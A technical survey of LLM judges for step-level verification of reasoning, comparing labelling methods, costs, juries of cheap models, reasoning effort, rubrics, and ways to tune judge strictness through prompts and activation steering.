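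The table's figure for injection is based on a full critique to verify the original solution (16,000), a call to rewrite one step (1,500) and a short critique to check the new step (2,600). Verification makes up most of the total, so reusing a verified solution greatly reduces the total per error. If ten errors are injected into separate copies of one solution, the total is 5,700 per error. If the check rejects a third of the rewrites, the amount needed for rewriting and checking rises by half for each accepted error.

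By the same measure, Monte Carlo estimation costs about nine times as much as critiquing each step. Writing eight continuations after each of the first nine steps takes 36,000 tokens, which cost as much as reading 180,000. However, the model that writes the continuations can be much smaller and cheaper than the judge.

These costs also explain why designers train PRMs on a judge's labels. If cost per token is proportional to model size, a PRM a tenth as large as the judge scores the ten-step solution for about 100, compared with 16,000 for a single critique. Leaving aside the cost of training, the savings cover the cost of the labels once the PRM has scored about as many solutions as the judge labelled.

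### Choosing a cheaper judge

The price of the model can affect the cost of labelling more than the number of tokens does. Xu and colleagues needed labels for solutions with about 250 short steps each. To limit the cost, they labelled only 240 solutions per benchmark and used GPT-5-mini instead of Claude Opus 4.7.

Xu and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.7 as judges on one benchmark of more than 60,000 steps, and the two agreed on 88 percent of them. GPT-5-mini marked 19.2 percent of the steps as wrong, while Opus marked 10.1 percent. By their figures, GPT-5-mini missed about 14 percent of the errors that Opus flagged, although they write that it almost never missed one. Opus had passed more than half of the steps that GPT-5-mini marked as wrong. If Opus was right about those steps, the cheaper judge's labels contain many false alarms.

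### Three cheap judges instead of one expensive one

Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested whether several cheap judges can replace an expensive one. Each judge, or juror, independently reads the problem and the numbered steps and lists the defects it finds. For each defect, it gives the affected steps, an explanation, a severity and a quotation as evidence.

The system then combines the lists in one of two ways:

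- **Consolidation.** One more call gives a model the solution and all the lists. It checks each finding against the solution, merges duplicates and adds any errors that the jurors missed.
- **Deliberation.** The jurors debate their findings. A moderator, which sees the discussion but not the problem or the solution, chooses who speaks next and what they should address. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, when everyone agrees, or when the arguments start to repeat. A defect stays on the final list if a majority supports it or nobody disputes it.

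GPT-5.4 was the best single judge on Hard2Verify, with a Balanced F1 of 83.9 on individual steps. Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. The open models scored from about 50 to 69.

The next table compares Opus 4.6 with three copies of gpt-oss-120b on the benchmark's 200 solutions. Token counts are in millions.

| | Opus 4.6 alone | Three copies, consolidation | Three copies, deliberation |
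|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 200 | 800 | 2,173 |
| Tokens read | 1.3 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Tokens written | 2.9 | 9.3 | 16.1 |
| Total cost | $79.13 | $6.50 | $12.35 |
| Balanced F1 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 82.3 |

The debating copies wrote more than five times as many tokens as Opus, but each token cost about a fortieth as much. Consolidation cost 8 percent as much as Opus and deliberation cost 16 percent as much, and both were more accurate than Opus.

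GPT-5.4 alone scored 1.6 points more than the debating copies. Its score has a margin of error of 2.8 points, so the two may be equally accurate. Wang and colleagues say the jury costs a fraction of what GPT-5.4 does, but they give no price or token count for GPT-5.4.

The choice of prompt may have exaggerated the benefit of a jury. Each copy of gpt-oss-120b scored 67 to 69 alone, whereas Pandit and colleagues got 74.6 from the same model with a simpler prompt. Wang and colleagues tried that simpler prompt with GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3, slightly better than with their own prompt. They don't report a score for Opus 4.6 with the simpler prompt.

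### Why pooling worked better than voting

The copies of gpt-oss-120b rarely flagged correct steps, but each caught only 52 to 55 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose steps 3, 6 and 9 of a solution are wrong. One copy flags step 3, another flags step 6, and the third flags steps 3 and 9. A majority vote keeps only step 3, while pooling all the flags catches all three errors.

Across the juries tested, majority voting caught 38 to 63 percent of wrong steps and scored roughly 9 to 26 points below deliberation. Pooling every flagged step captured most of deliberation's gain over voting. With three copies of gpt-oss-120b, pooling caught 74.1 percent of the wrong steps, and about 81 percent of the steps it flagged were wrong. These figures imply a Balanced F1 of about 80, almost the same as consolidation. A designer who needs only step labels can skip the fourth call, which consolidates the findings.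 Consolidation is more useful when someone will read the findings, because it removes duplicates and contradictions.

The three copies still missed many of the same wrong steps. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught about 90 percent of the wrong steps.

Combining different models did not make up for using weaker ones. A jury of five small and medium-sized open models scored 80.8 after deliberation, which was lower than the score from three copies of gpt-oss-120b, the strongest of the five. Three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored 72.5. Adding four other strong models to GPT-5.4 raised its score only from 83.9 to 84.4.

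Changing the model that combines the jurors' findings moved the consolidation scores of two juries by more than 6 points, compared with about 3 or 4 for deliberation. Using a weak model for that last call could therefore lose much of what the jurors found.

The low price also leaves out the delay. Consolidation takes only as long as two consecutive calls because the jurors can work at the same time. Deliberation averaged about 11 calls per solution, and most of them have to wait for the one before. That delay may be acceptable for filtering a dataset overnight, but not for a search that needs a verdict after every step.

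Three debating copies of gpt-oss-120b had a smaller advantage over Opus 4.6 on DeltaBench, a benchmark of long reasoning in mathematics, science and programming. They scored 61.5, while Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.4 scored 61.8.

### What a written diagnosis adds

Wang and colleagues also measured how much a written diagnosis helps a solver. They had Nemotron 3 Super, an open model from NVIDIA, write 64 solutions to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME competition. A jury of four other open models found at least one defect in 877 of the 1,920 solutions.

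The solver then tried each of these problems again in two ways. In one, it saw its old solution and the numbers of the faulty steps. In the other, it also saw the jury's explanation and severity rating for each defect.

| | Step numbers only | With diagnosis and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after the retry | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 146 of 372 | 181 of 372 |
| Right answers lost | 27 of 505 | 18 of 505 |

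Before the retry, 57.6 percent of these solutions had the right answer. The solver never retried without feedback, so part of the rise to 71.2 percent may come from having another attempt. The further 5 points are better evidence that the written feedback helped, because the solver saw the same step numbers in both conditions. The test doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the severity rating.

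### When reading costs more than writing

Output made up 92 percent of the Opus 4.6 bill on Hard2Verify. Input makes up a larger share when the judge evaluates an agent that operates a computer, because it has to look at a screenshot for every step. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA studied such judges in *OSWorld-Pro*, using 305 desktop tasks that took an agent 55 steps on average.

One study divided each task into subgoals, such as "create the spreadsheet" and "insert a chart". For every step, the judge identified which subgoal the agent was pursuing and assessed whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. People spent more than 5,000 hours answering the same questions, or roughly 18 minutes per step. The most expensive judge in the study cost about 1.5 cents per step.

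The first design required too many calls because it asked the judge separately about every combination of step and subgoal. An average task took about 500 calls before any follow-up questions. The next design used one call per step and told the judge which subgoals the earlier steps had pursued. The final design put the whole run into a single call. This was far more efficient, but a request could contain hundreds of screenshots, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted it.

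The table gives each model's average agreement with the human labels over the four questions and its cost for judging all 305 tasks. Agreement is the mean of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers. A second human annotator scored 95.4. Sol is the most expensive of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna is the cheapest.

| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 / $189 | 77.2 / $95 | 71.0 / $9.53 |
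| Low | 78.4 / $193 | 75.6 / $98 | 70.6 / $9.66 |
| Medium | 80.1 / $199 | 76.2 / $99 | 71.3 / $9.90 |
| High | 81.5 / $206 | 77.1 / $103 | 72.9 / $11.28 |
| Extra high | 82.0 / $220 | 79.3 / $115 | 74.5 / $13.11 |
| Maximum | 82.0 / $250 | 80.9 / $155 | 75.7 / $15.45 |

Raising Sol's effort from none to maximum increased its cost by only a third, because reading the runs alone cost about $176. The last increase in effort added $30 without improving the average.

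A cheaper model at higher reasoning effort often beat a more expensive one at lower effort. Terra at maximum effort did slightly better than Sol at medium effort and cost 22 percent less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

Models sometimes scored lower with a little reasoning than with none. Terra's score fell from 77.2 without reasoning to 75.6 at low effort, and didn't clearly pass 77.2 until extra high effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning budget may cut the model's thinking short. Luna's score also fell, but only by 0.4 points, which is within the variation they saw between repeated runs. Sol's score rose with each increase in effort up to extra high.

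More reasoning did not help with every question. Sol's score for recognising completed subgoals rose from 67.8 with no reasoning to 94.3 at maximum effort, but its score for feasibility fell from 67.5 to 61.9. It called subgoals infeasible 9.7 percent of the time without reasoning and 5.1 percent at maximum effort, while humans did so 15.3 percent of the time. For a designer who mainly needs to know when an agent is stuck, maximum effort would cost more and give less accurate judgements.

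### Reasoning or a longer prompt

Instead of having the judge reason, a designer can give it examples, a rubric or a reference answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using small Qwen 3 models. The judges chose the better of two whole answers, so the results don't measure accuracy on single steps. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

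The table shows the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, averaged over four kinds of question. The last column shows how much computation each method uses relative to a bare verdict.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer | 85.3% | 1.4 |
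| Reasoning before the verdict | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Adding reasoning to the verdict gave the largest gain and took less than twice the computation of a verdict alone. Combining three verdicts tripled the computation and gained about one point. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the reference answers, and the table doesn't include the computation this took.

Paying by the token can change the ranking by cost. Suppose the bare prompt is 1,000 tokens long. Reasoning adds about 820 written tokens, which raises the cost to that of reading about 5,100 tokens. The seven examples lengthen the prompt to about 8,200 tokens, but they are the same in every call, so they can be cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the prompt costs as much as about 1,700 ordinary tokens. The examples would then be cheaper than reasoning, though still less accurate.

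The best choice also depended on the type of question. On reasoning problems, which are the closest to step checking, having the judge reason before answering raised accuracy from 77 to 96 percent but took about 2.5 times the computation. On safety questions, using a rubric gave 95 percent accuracy, compared with 88 percent for reasoning first. Jayarao and colleagues think this is because safety judgements require applying a specific policy, which the rubric spells out.

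Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, chose the better answer less than half of the time on safety questions and difficult chat questions. Random guessing would have been more accurate and used less compute.

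## How far the designer can control what is judged

Spending more on a judge doesn't help if the judge assesses something other than what the designer intended. A designer can try to control what counts as an error, how strict the judge is, and which errors appear in the data. The four methods differ in how much control they give over each of these.

| Method | What counts as an error | Strictness | Which errors appear |
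|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | A rule in the prompt | A threshold on the score | Those the solver made |
| Critique | A rule in the prompt | The wording, or the number of votes needed to reject a step | Those the solver made |
| Pairwise comparison | Only what makes one step better | None | Those the solver made |
| Error injection | The designer's list of error types | Matters only when checking the altered step | The type and position the designer picks |

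### Writing down what counts as an error

In long reasoning, a model often makes a mistake, builds on it for a while and then corrects it. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) includes two rules for this in its judge's prompt. The judge must mark a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error, unless the step corrects the error or tries a new approach. It must mark a step correct if the step makes a proper correction or starts a sound new approach. The prompt also gives the reference answer, and the last step counts as correct only if it reaches that answer.

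In one of their examples, a solver has to find which of five runners had the second-highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, but in step 5 the solver divides the wrong way round and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. It relies on this speed in steps 6 to 8, corrects it in step 9 and finishes with the right answer in step 11. The labels depend on the rule:

| Rule | Steps 1–4 | Step 5 | Steps 6–8 | Steps 9–11 |
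|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Correct | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Reject everything after the first error | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Yang and colleagues | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

The same solution therefore has one, seven or four wrong steps. Step 6 also contains acceptable speeds for three other runners, but the whole step gets one label, and it counts as wrong because its ranking uses Briana's speed.

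PRMs that learned from other rules can do badly on solutions in which the solver corrects a mistake. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 93 percent of error-free solutions but only 59 percent of self-corrected ones. For Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the figures were 79 and 27 percent. Yang and colleagues count these rejections as errors by the PRM because the final answers were right, whereas ProcessBench would count the same solutions as faulty because each contains a wrong step.

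They also tested whether labels after the first error improve a PRM. One PRM learned from all the labels, and a second learned only from those up to the first error in the same solutions. When each PRM picked the best of 64 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, the first reached 79.2 percent accuracy and the second 78.0 percent. A third PRM also learned only from labels up to the first error, but with enough extra solutions to match the first PRM's total number of labels, and it reached 79.2 percent. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the first PRM solved seven, the second six and the third five. Labels after the first error seem to help mainly by providing more labels per solution, since their advantage nearly disappears when the total number of labels is equal.

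A judge may also lack the ability to apply a clear rule. Yang and colleagues gave the same prompt to three models and had people review each verdict and the reason for it. The reviewers accepted 66.8 percent of GPT-4o's judgements, 72.6 percent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 96.3 percent of o1's. Because the reviewers saw the judge's reasons first, they may have been too ready to agree.

Small differences in wording can widen the definition of an error. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, the judge rejects steps that the solver later had to correct, and the prompt's list of flaws includes a "misleading direction". The judge could therefore label a true statement "incorrect" because it leads the solver to a dead end.

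### A rubric for each problem

A general rule can't tell the judge that the tax belongs on the sale price. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, therefore give the judge a separate rubric for each problem. GPT-5 first solves the problem several times. It then compares its right and wrong solutions and writes up to eight items that capture the differences. For the coat problem, the rubric might include:

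- Suggested: finds the sale price, $40.
- Suggested: takes the tax on the sale price.
- Pitfall: takes the tax on the original $50.
- Bonus: multiplies $50 by 0.8 × 1.1 in one step.

The judge, gpt-oss-20B, decides whether each item applies and, if so, at which step. The suggested items share 0.8 points, the pitfalls share −1 and the bonuses share 1. The original coat solution gets 0.4 points at step 2 for the sale price and −1 at step 3 for the tax. The method then compares each step's total with the totals for the same step number in other attempts at the problem, and uses the result as a reward in reinforcement learning.

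A solver that takes the bonus route misses both suggested items, but the bonus makes up for the lost points. A valid route that GPT-5 never tried may get no points. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may favour GPT-5's way of reasoning.

To check the judge, two of the researchers marked 664 rubric items from 100 solutions. They agreed with the judge on 89.3 percent of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.76. When the researchers and the judge both named a step, they named the same one 80.7 percent of the time.

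Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says yes, then

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

The published figures imply that e, the chance agreement, is about 0.554, since (0.893 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.554) = 0.76. The judge's agreement was therefore about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority vote of three judges matched people's overall preferences 69.2 percent of the time, but chance alone would give about 56 percent, so kappa was only 0.30.

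A judge can also mark a rubric item wrongly when "true" means something bad, as it does for a pitfall. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried a criterion that a reply fails if it asks the user follow-up questions. Given a reply that was only such a question, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the reply should fail, then marked the criterion as met. It is safest to word every item so that "true" means the step is good.

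Adding more labels makes a rubric finer but can lower agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which tests judges on research reports, agreement with people was about 20 points higher with two labels than with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity. But chance agreement is also lower with three labels. On the measure used, an average of the F1 scores for each label, a judge guessing at random among equally common labels would score about 50 with two labels and 33 with three. A third label did help Andrade and colleagues' judges recognise more failures, so a designer should test both versions.

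### The same rubric can still leave judges too strict or too lenient

Two judges given the same criteria can apply them with different strictness. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 600 of 2,793 judgements, and in 75 percent of those, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were stricter than people. They agreed with 89 to 98 percent of the violations that people found, but with only 22 to 49 percent of the items that people marked as satisfied.

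Whether a designer should want a stricter judge depends on the use. Take 1,000 steps, of which 900 are correct and 100 are wrong, and two settings of one judge:

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps caught | 50 | 80 |
| False alarms | 18 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 74% | 45% |
| Wrong steps among those passed | 5.4% | 2.4% |
| Balanced F1 | 66 | 84 |

The strict setting catches 30 more errors than the lenient one but raises 81 more false alarms. It suits someone filtering a large dataset, or an auditor who has time to check every flag. The lenient setting suits uses where false alarms do more harm, such as revision by a solver or a search that keeps only a few paths.

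The strict setting scores much higher on balanced F1, even though most of its flags are false. Balanced F1 gives wrong and correct steps equal weight, although correct steps are nine times as common here. So a higher benchmark score is not enough reason to make a judge stricter.

### Rewording the prompt

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, measured strictness by two kinds of mistake: passing a whole solution that contains an error (under-critical) and rejecting a fully correct one (over-critical). A judge can also reject a faulty solution but name the wrong step, so its ProcessBench accuracy on faulty solutions depends on skill as well as strictness.

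They compared the standard ProcessBench prompt with a longer one, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, that tells the judge to be "as critical as possible" and to check each paragraph by recalculation or other means. They also tried two additions to the longer prompt: a majority vote over four critiques, and VerifySteer, a method that changes the model's internal activations. The table gives averages over the four ProcessBench sets.

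| Judge | Method | Errors located | Correct solutions passed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard prompt | 12.0% | 85.5% | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt | 16.0% | 60.5% | 25.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt, four votes | 16.2% | 67.8% | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Critical prompt, VerifySteer | 19.1% | 68.8% | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Standard prompt | 55.2% | 82.2% | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt | 60.6% | 83.2% | 69.9 |
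| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt, four votes | 64.3% | 82.8% | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critical prompt, VerifySteer | 63.7% | 83.7% | 72.3 |

The critical prompt raised both models' F1 scores. The smaller model mostly became stricter. It located 4 more errors per hundred faulty solutions but also rejected 25 more correct solutions per hundred. Its F1 still rose because F1 is a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lower of the two rates. The larger model improved slightly on correct solutions as well, so it probably checked the work more carefully. It also used 27 percent more computation.

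The same prompt failed to improve Qwen3-8B on Hard2Verify. Zhou and colleagues ran the model in thinking mode on this benchmark, so it reasoned at length before answering, but they turned that mode off for ProcessBench. The failure may therefore be due to the thinking mode as well as to the harder problems, since a reasoning model may recalculate without being told to. After they switched to a prompt adapted from Pandit and colleagues, which describes the judge as a "strict, reliable math grader", the share of errors located rose from 12.8 to 18.0 percent, while the share of correct solutions passed fell from 94.0 to 78.6 percent.

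The effect of such wording also varies between models. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave three models the same prompt and correct ProcessBench solutions, with reasoning switched off. Qwen3.6-27B wrongly rejected 18.5 percent of the solutions, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 23.2 percent and Ministral-3-14B 69.1 percent. A strong instruction to be lenient lowered these rates by 4.1, 1.8 and 13.9 points, though the 1.8-point drop may be noise. An instruction to be strict raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's rate by 12.3 points. Two Gemma models barely responded to either instruction.

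A judge's strictness can also shift unintentionally. In some tests, the conversation already contained a different solution that the judge had checked and repaired. The three models then wrongly rejected correct solutions less often, by 2.8 to 11.5 points, than after an unrelated exchange of the same length, but they showed no clear improvement in telling correct solutions from faulty ones. Starting each judgement in a fresh conversation avoids this shift.

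A clearer rule would have prevented few of these false alarms. One of the researchers read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and found that 41 were wrong, 8 were defensible on a stricter reading, and one may have been a mistake in the benchmark. Allowing the two Qwen models to reason first reduced their false-alarm rates to about 6 percent. This was a much larger drop than the lenient instruction produced, but it took about 18 times as many output tokens.

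### Adjusting the judge's activations

A designer using an open-weight model can change how strictly it judges without changing the prompt. Zhou and colleagues noticed that Qwen3-8B's critiques often seemed to defend a verdict instead of working towards one. They suspected that, at the blank line before each paragraph of a critique, the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its next word) already showed whether it was about to accept the step.

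To test this, they collected several critiques of each faulty solution, some of which caught the error and some of which passed it. They averaged the activations at the blank line before the paragraph on the wrong step, separately for the two groups. The difference between the averages, d, points from wrongly passing a step to rightly rejecting it. While the judge writes a new critique, they change the activations h at each blank line to

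h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖,

where α sets the strength of the push and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The formula changes the direction of the activations but keeps their length.

On the competition problems, the best setting cut under-critical mistakes by 33 percent. A second direction, built from correct solutions, cut over-critical mistakes by 57 percent. The effect changed smoothly with α, so adjusting α gives finer control than rewording. In one case, the judge had copied a solver's false claim that −16 + 100 is 69. When pushed towards strictness, it recalculated the sum as 84 and rejected the step.

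Changing the judge's activations in the same way for every solution still trades missed errors for false alarms. So VerifySteer uses a small classifier to estimate from the activations whether each solution is correct. It then makes the judge stricter on solutions that are probably wrong and more lenient on those that are probably right. It doesn't change the activations where they already point in the intended direction.

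With Qwen3-8B, VerifySteer matched a vote over four critiques while using about a quarter of the computation. It helped most with FARE-20B, a model trained as a judge, whose F1 on Hard2Verify rose from 41.5 to 51.1. The published percentages imply that FARE-20B located 59 of 158 errors, up from 45, and passed 34 of 42 correct solutions, up from 32.

Part of this improvement comes from the classifier, which adds a second assessment of each solution. The method also needs thousands of labelled solutions. Zhou and colleagues chose where in the model to intervene partly based on results on ProcessBench's grade-school problems, and they used different intervention strengths for Qwen3-8B on the easier and harder sets, so the gains on new material may be smaller.

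### Choosing which errors appear

Ratings, critiques and comparisons can only assess the errors that a solver makes. Suppose a designer wants 500 labelled examples of the mistake of calculating tax on the original price. If 2 percent of sampled solutions contain this mistake and the judge catches 60 percent of them, the designer must sample about 41,700 solutions. With error injection, about 560 rewrites are enough if a tenth are harmless.

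A judge that misses some kinds of error more often than others also changes the mix of errors in the labelled data. Suppose a solver leaves out a case as often as it makes an arithmetic slip, and the judge catches 90 percent of the slips but only 30 percent of the omissions. Among the steps labelled as errors, slips will outnumber omissions three to one, and the omissions the judge missed will be labelled "correct". Error injection avoids this because its labels don't depend on the judge finding the errors.

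A designer can test whether a judge misses more errors late in a solution by inserting the same mistake at step 3 in one copy and at step 12 in another. In sampled solutions, later steps may also be harder, so the effects of position and difficulty are difficult to separate.

A designer can influence natural errors indirectly by choosing the solver. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with different rewards and had GPT-4o classify its mistakes. The model often contradicted itself when rewarded only for its steps, and made derivation and arithmetic errors when rewarded only for its final answer. Choosing the solver therefore gives the designer some control over the mix of errors, but not over what goes wrong in a particular step.

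A problem-specific rubric also gives the designer partial control. The designer can list a pitfall for the judge to look for, but can't make the solver fall into it. In the sample that Xie and colleagues checked, solvers fell into 2.5 percent of the listed pitfalls in correct solutions and 24.2 percent in incorrect ones. Error injection can supply the missing examples, though these may be easier to recognise than a solver's own mistakes.

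### Better judgements or only more uniform ones

The best evidence that finer control helps comes from training. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two ways, using the same rubrics and judge. Accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks averaged 69.0 percent when the rubric score applied to the whole solution and 72.5 percent when each rubric item's score applied to the step it concerned. The type of item mattered less, with accuracy between 70.9 and 72.0 percent when they used only suggested items, only pitfalls or only bonuses. The step-based method still reached 71.0 percent with the much smaller Qwen3-4B as the judge.

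These results show that the step labels were useful, but not that the rubric made each verdict more accurate. The judge also agreed with itself far more often than with people. When Xie and colleagues had it judge 10 solutions ten times each, its verdicts agreed 98.3 percent of the time and its choice of step 99.7 percent. But it matched the human choice of step only 80.7 percent of the time, so most of its disagreement with people was systematic.

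Han and Kim tested whether clearer rules bring judges' scores closer to human ratings. Five models scored news summaries, medical conversations and dialogue replies against written rubrics. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human ratings.

On the summaries, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.58 to 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while their rank correlation with expert ratings went from 0.50 to 0.49. Rewriting the same number of other clauses left agreement between judges almost unchanged, at 0.57. The correlation with experts was then 0.52, though that small advantage may be chance. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

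The same thing could happen with reasoning steps. Suppose five judges disagree about step 4 of the coat solution, which correctly adds a tax amount that an earlier step got wrong. A new rule to reject every step built on an error would settle the disagreement. But if the human annotators gave credit for carried-forward errors, all five judges would now be wrong. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, then consulting the original annotation instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.
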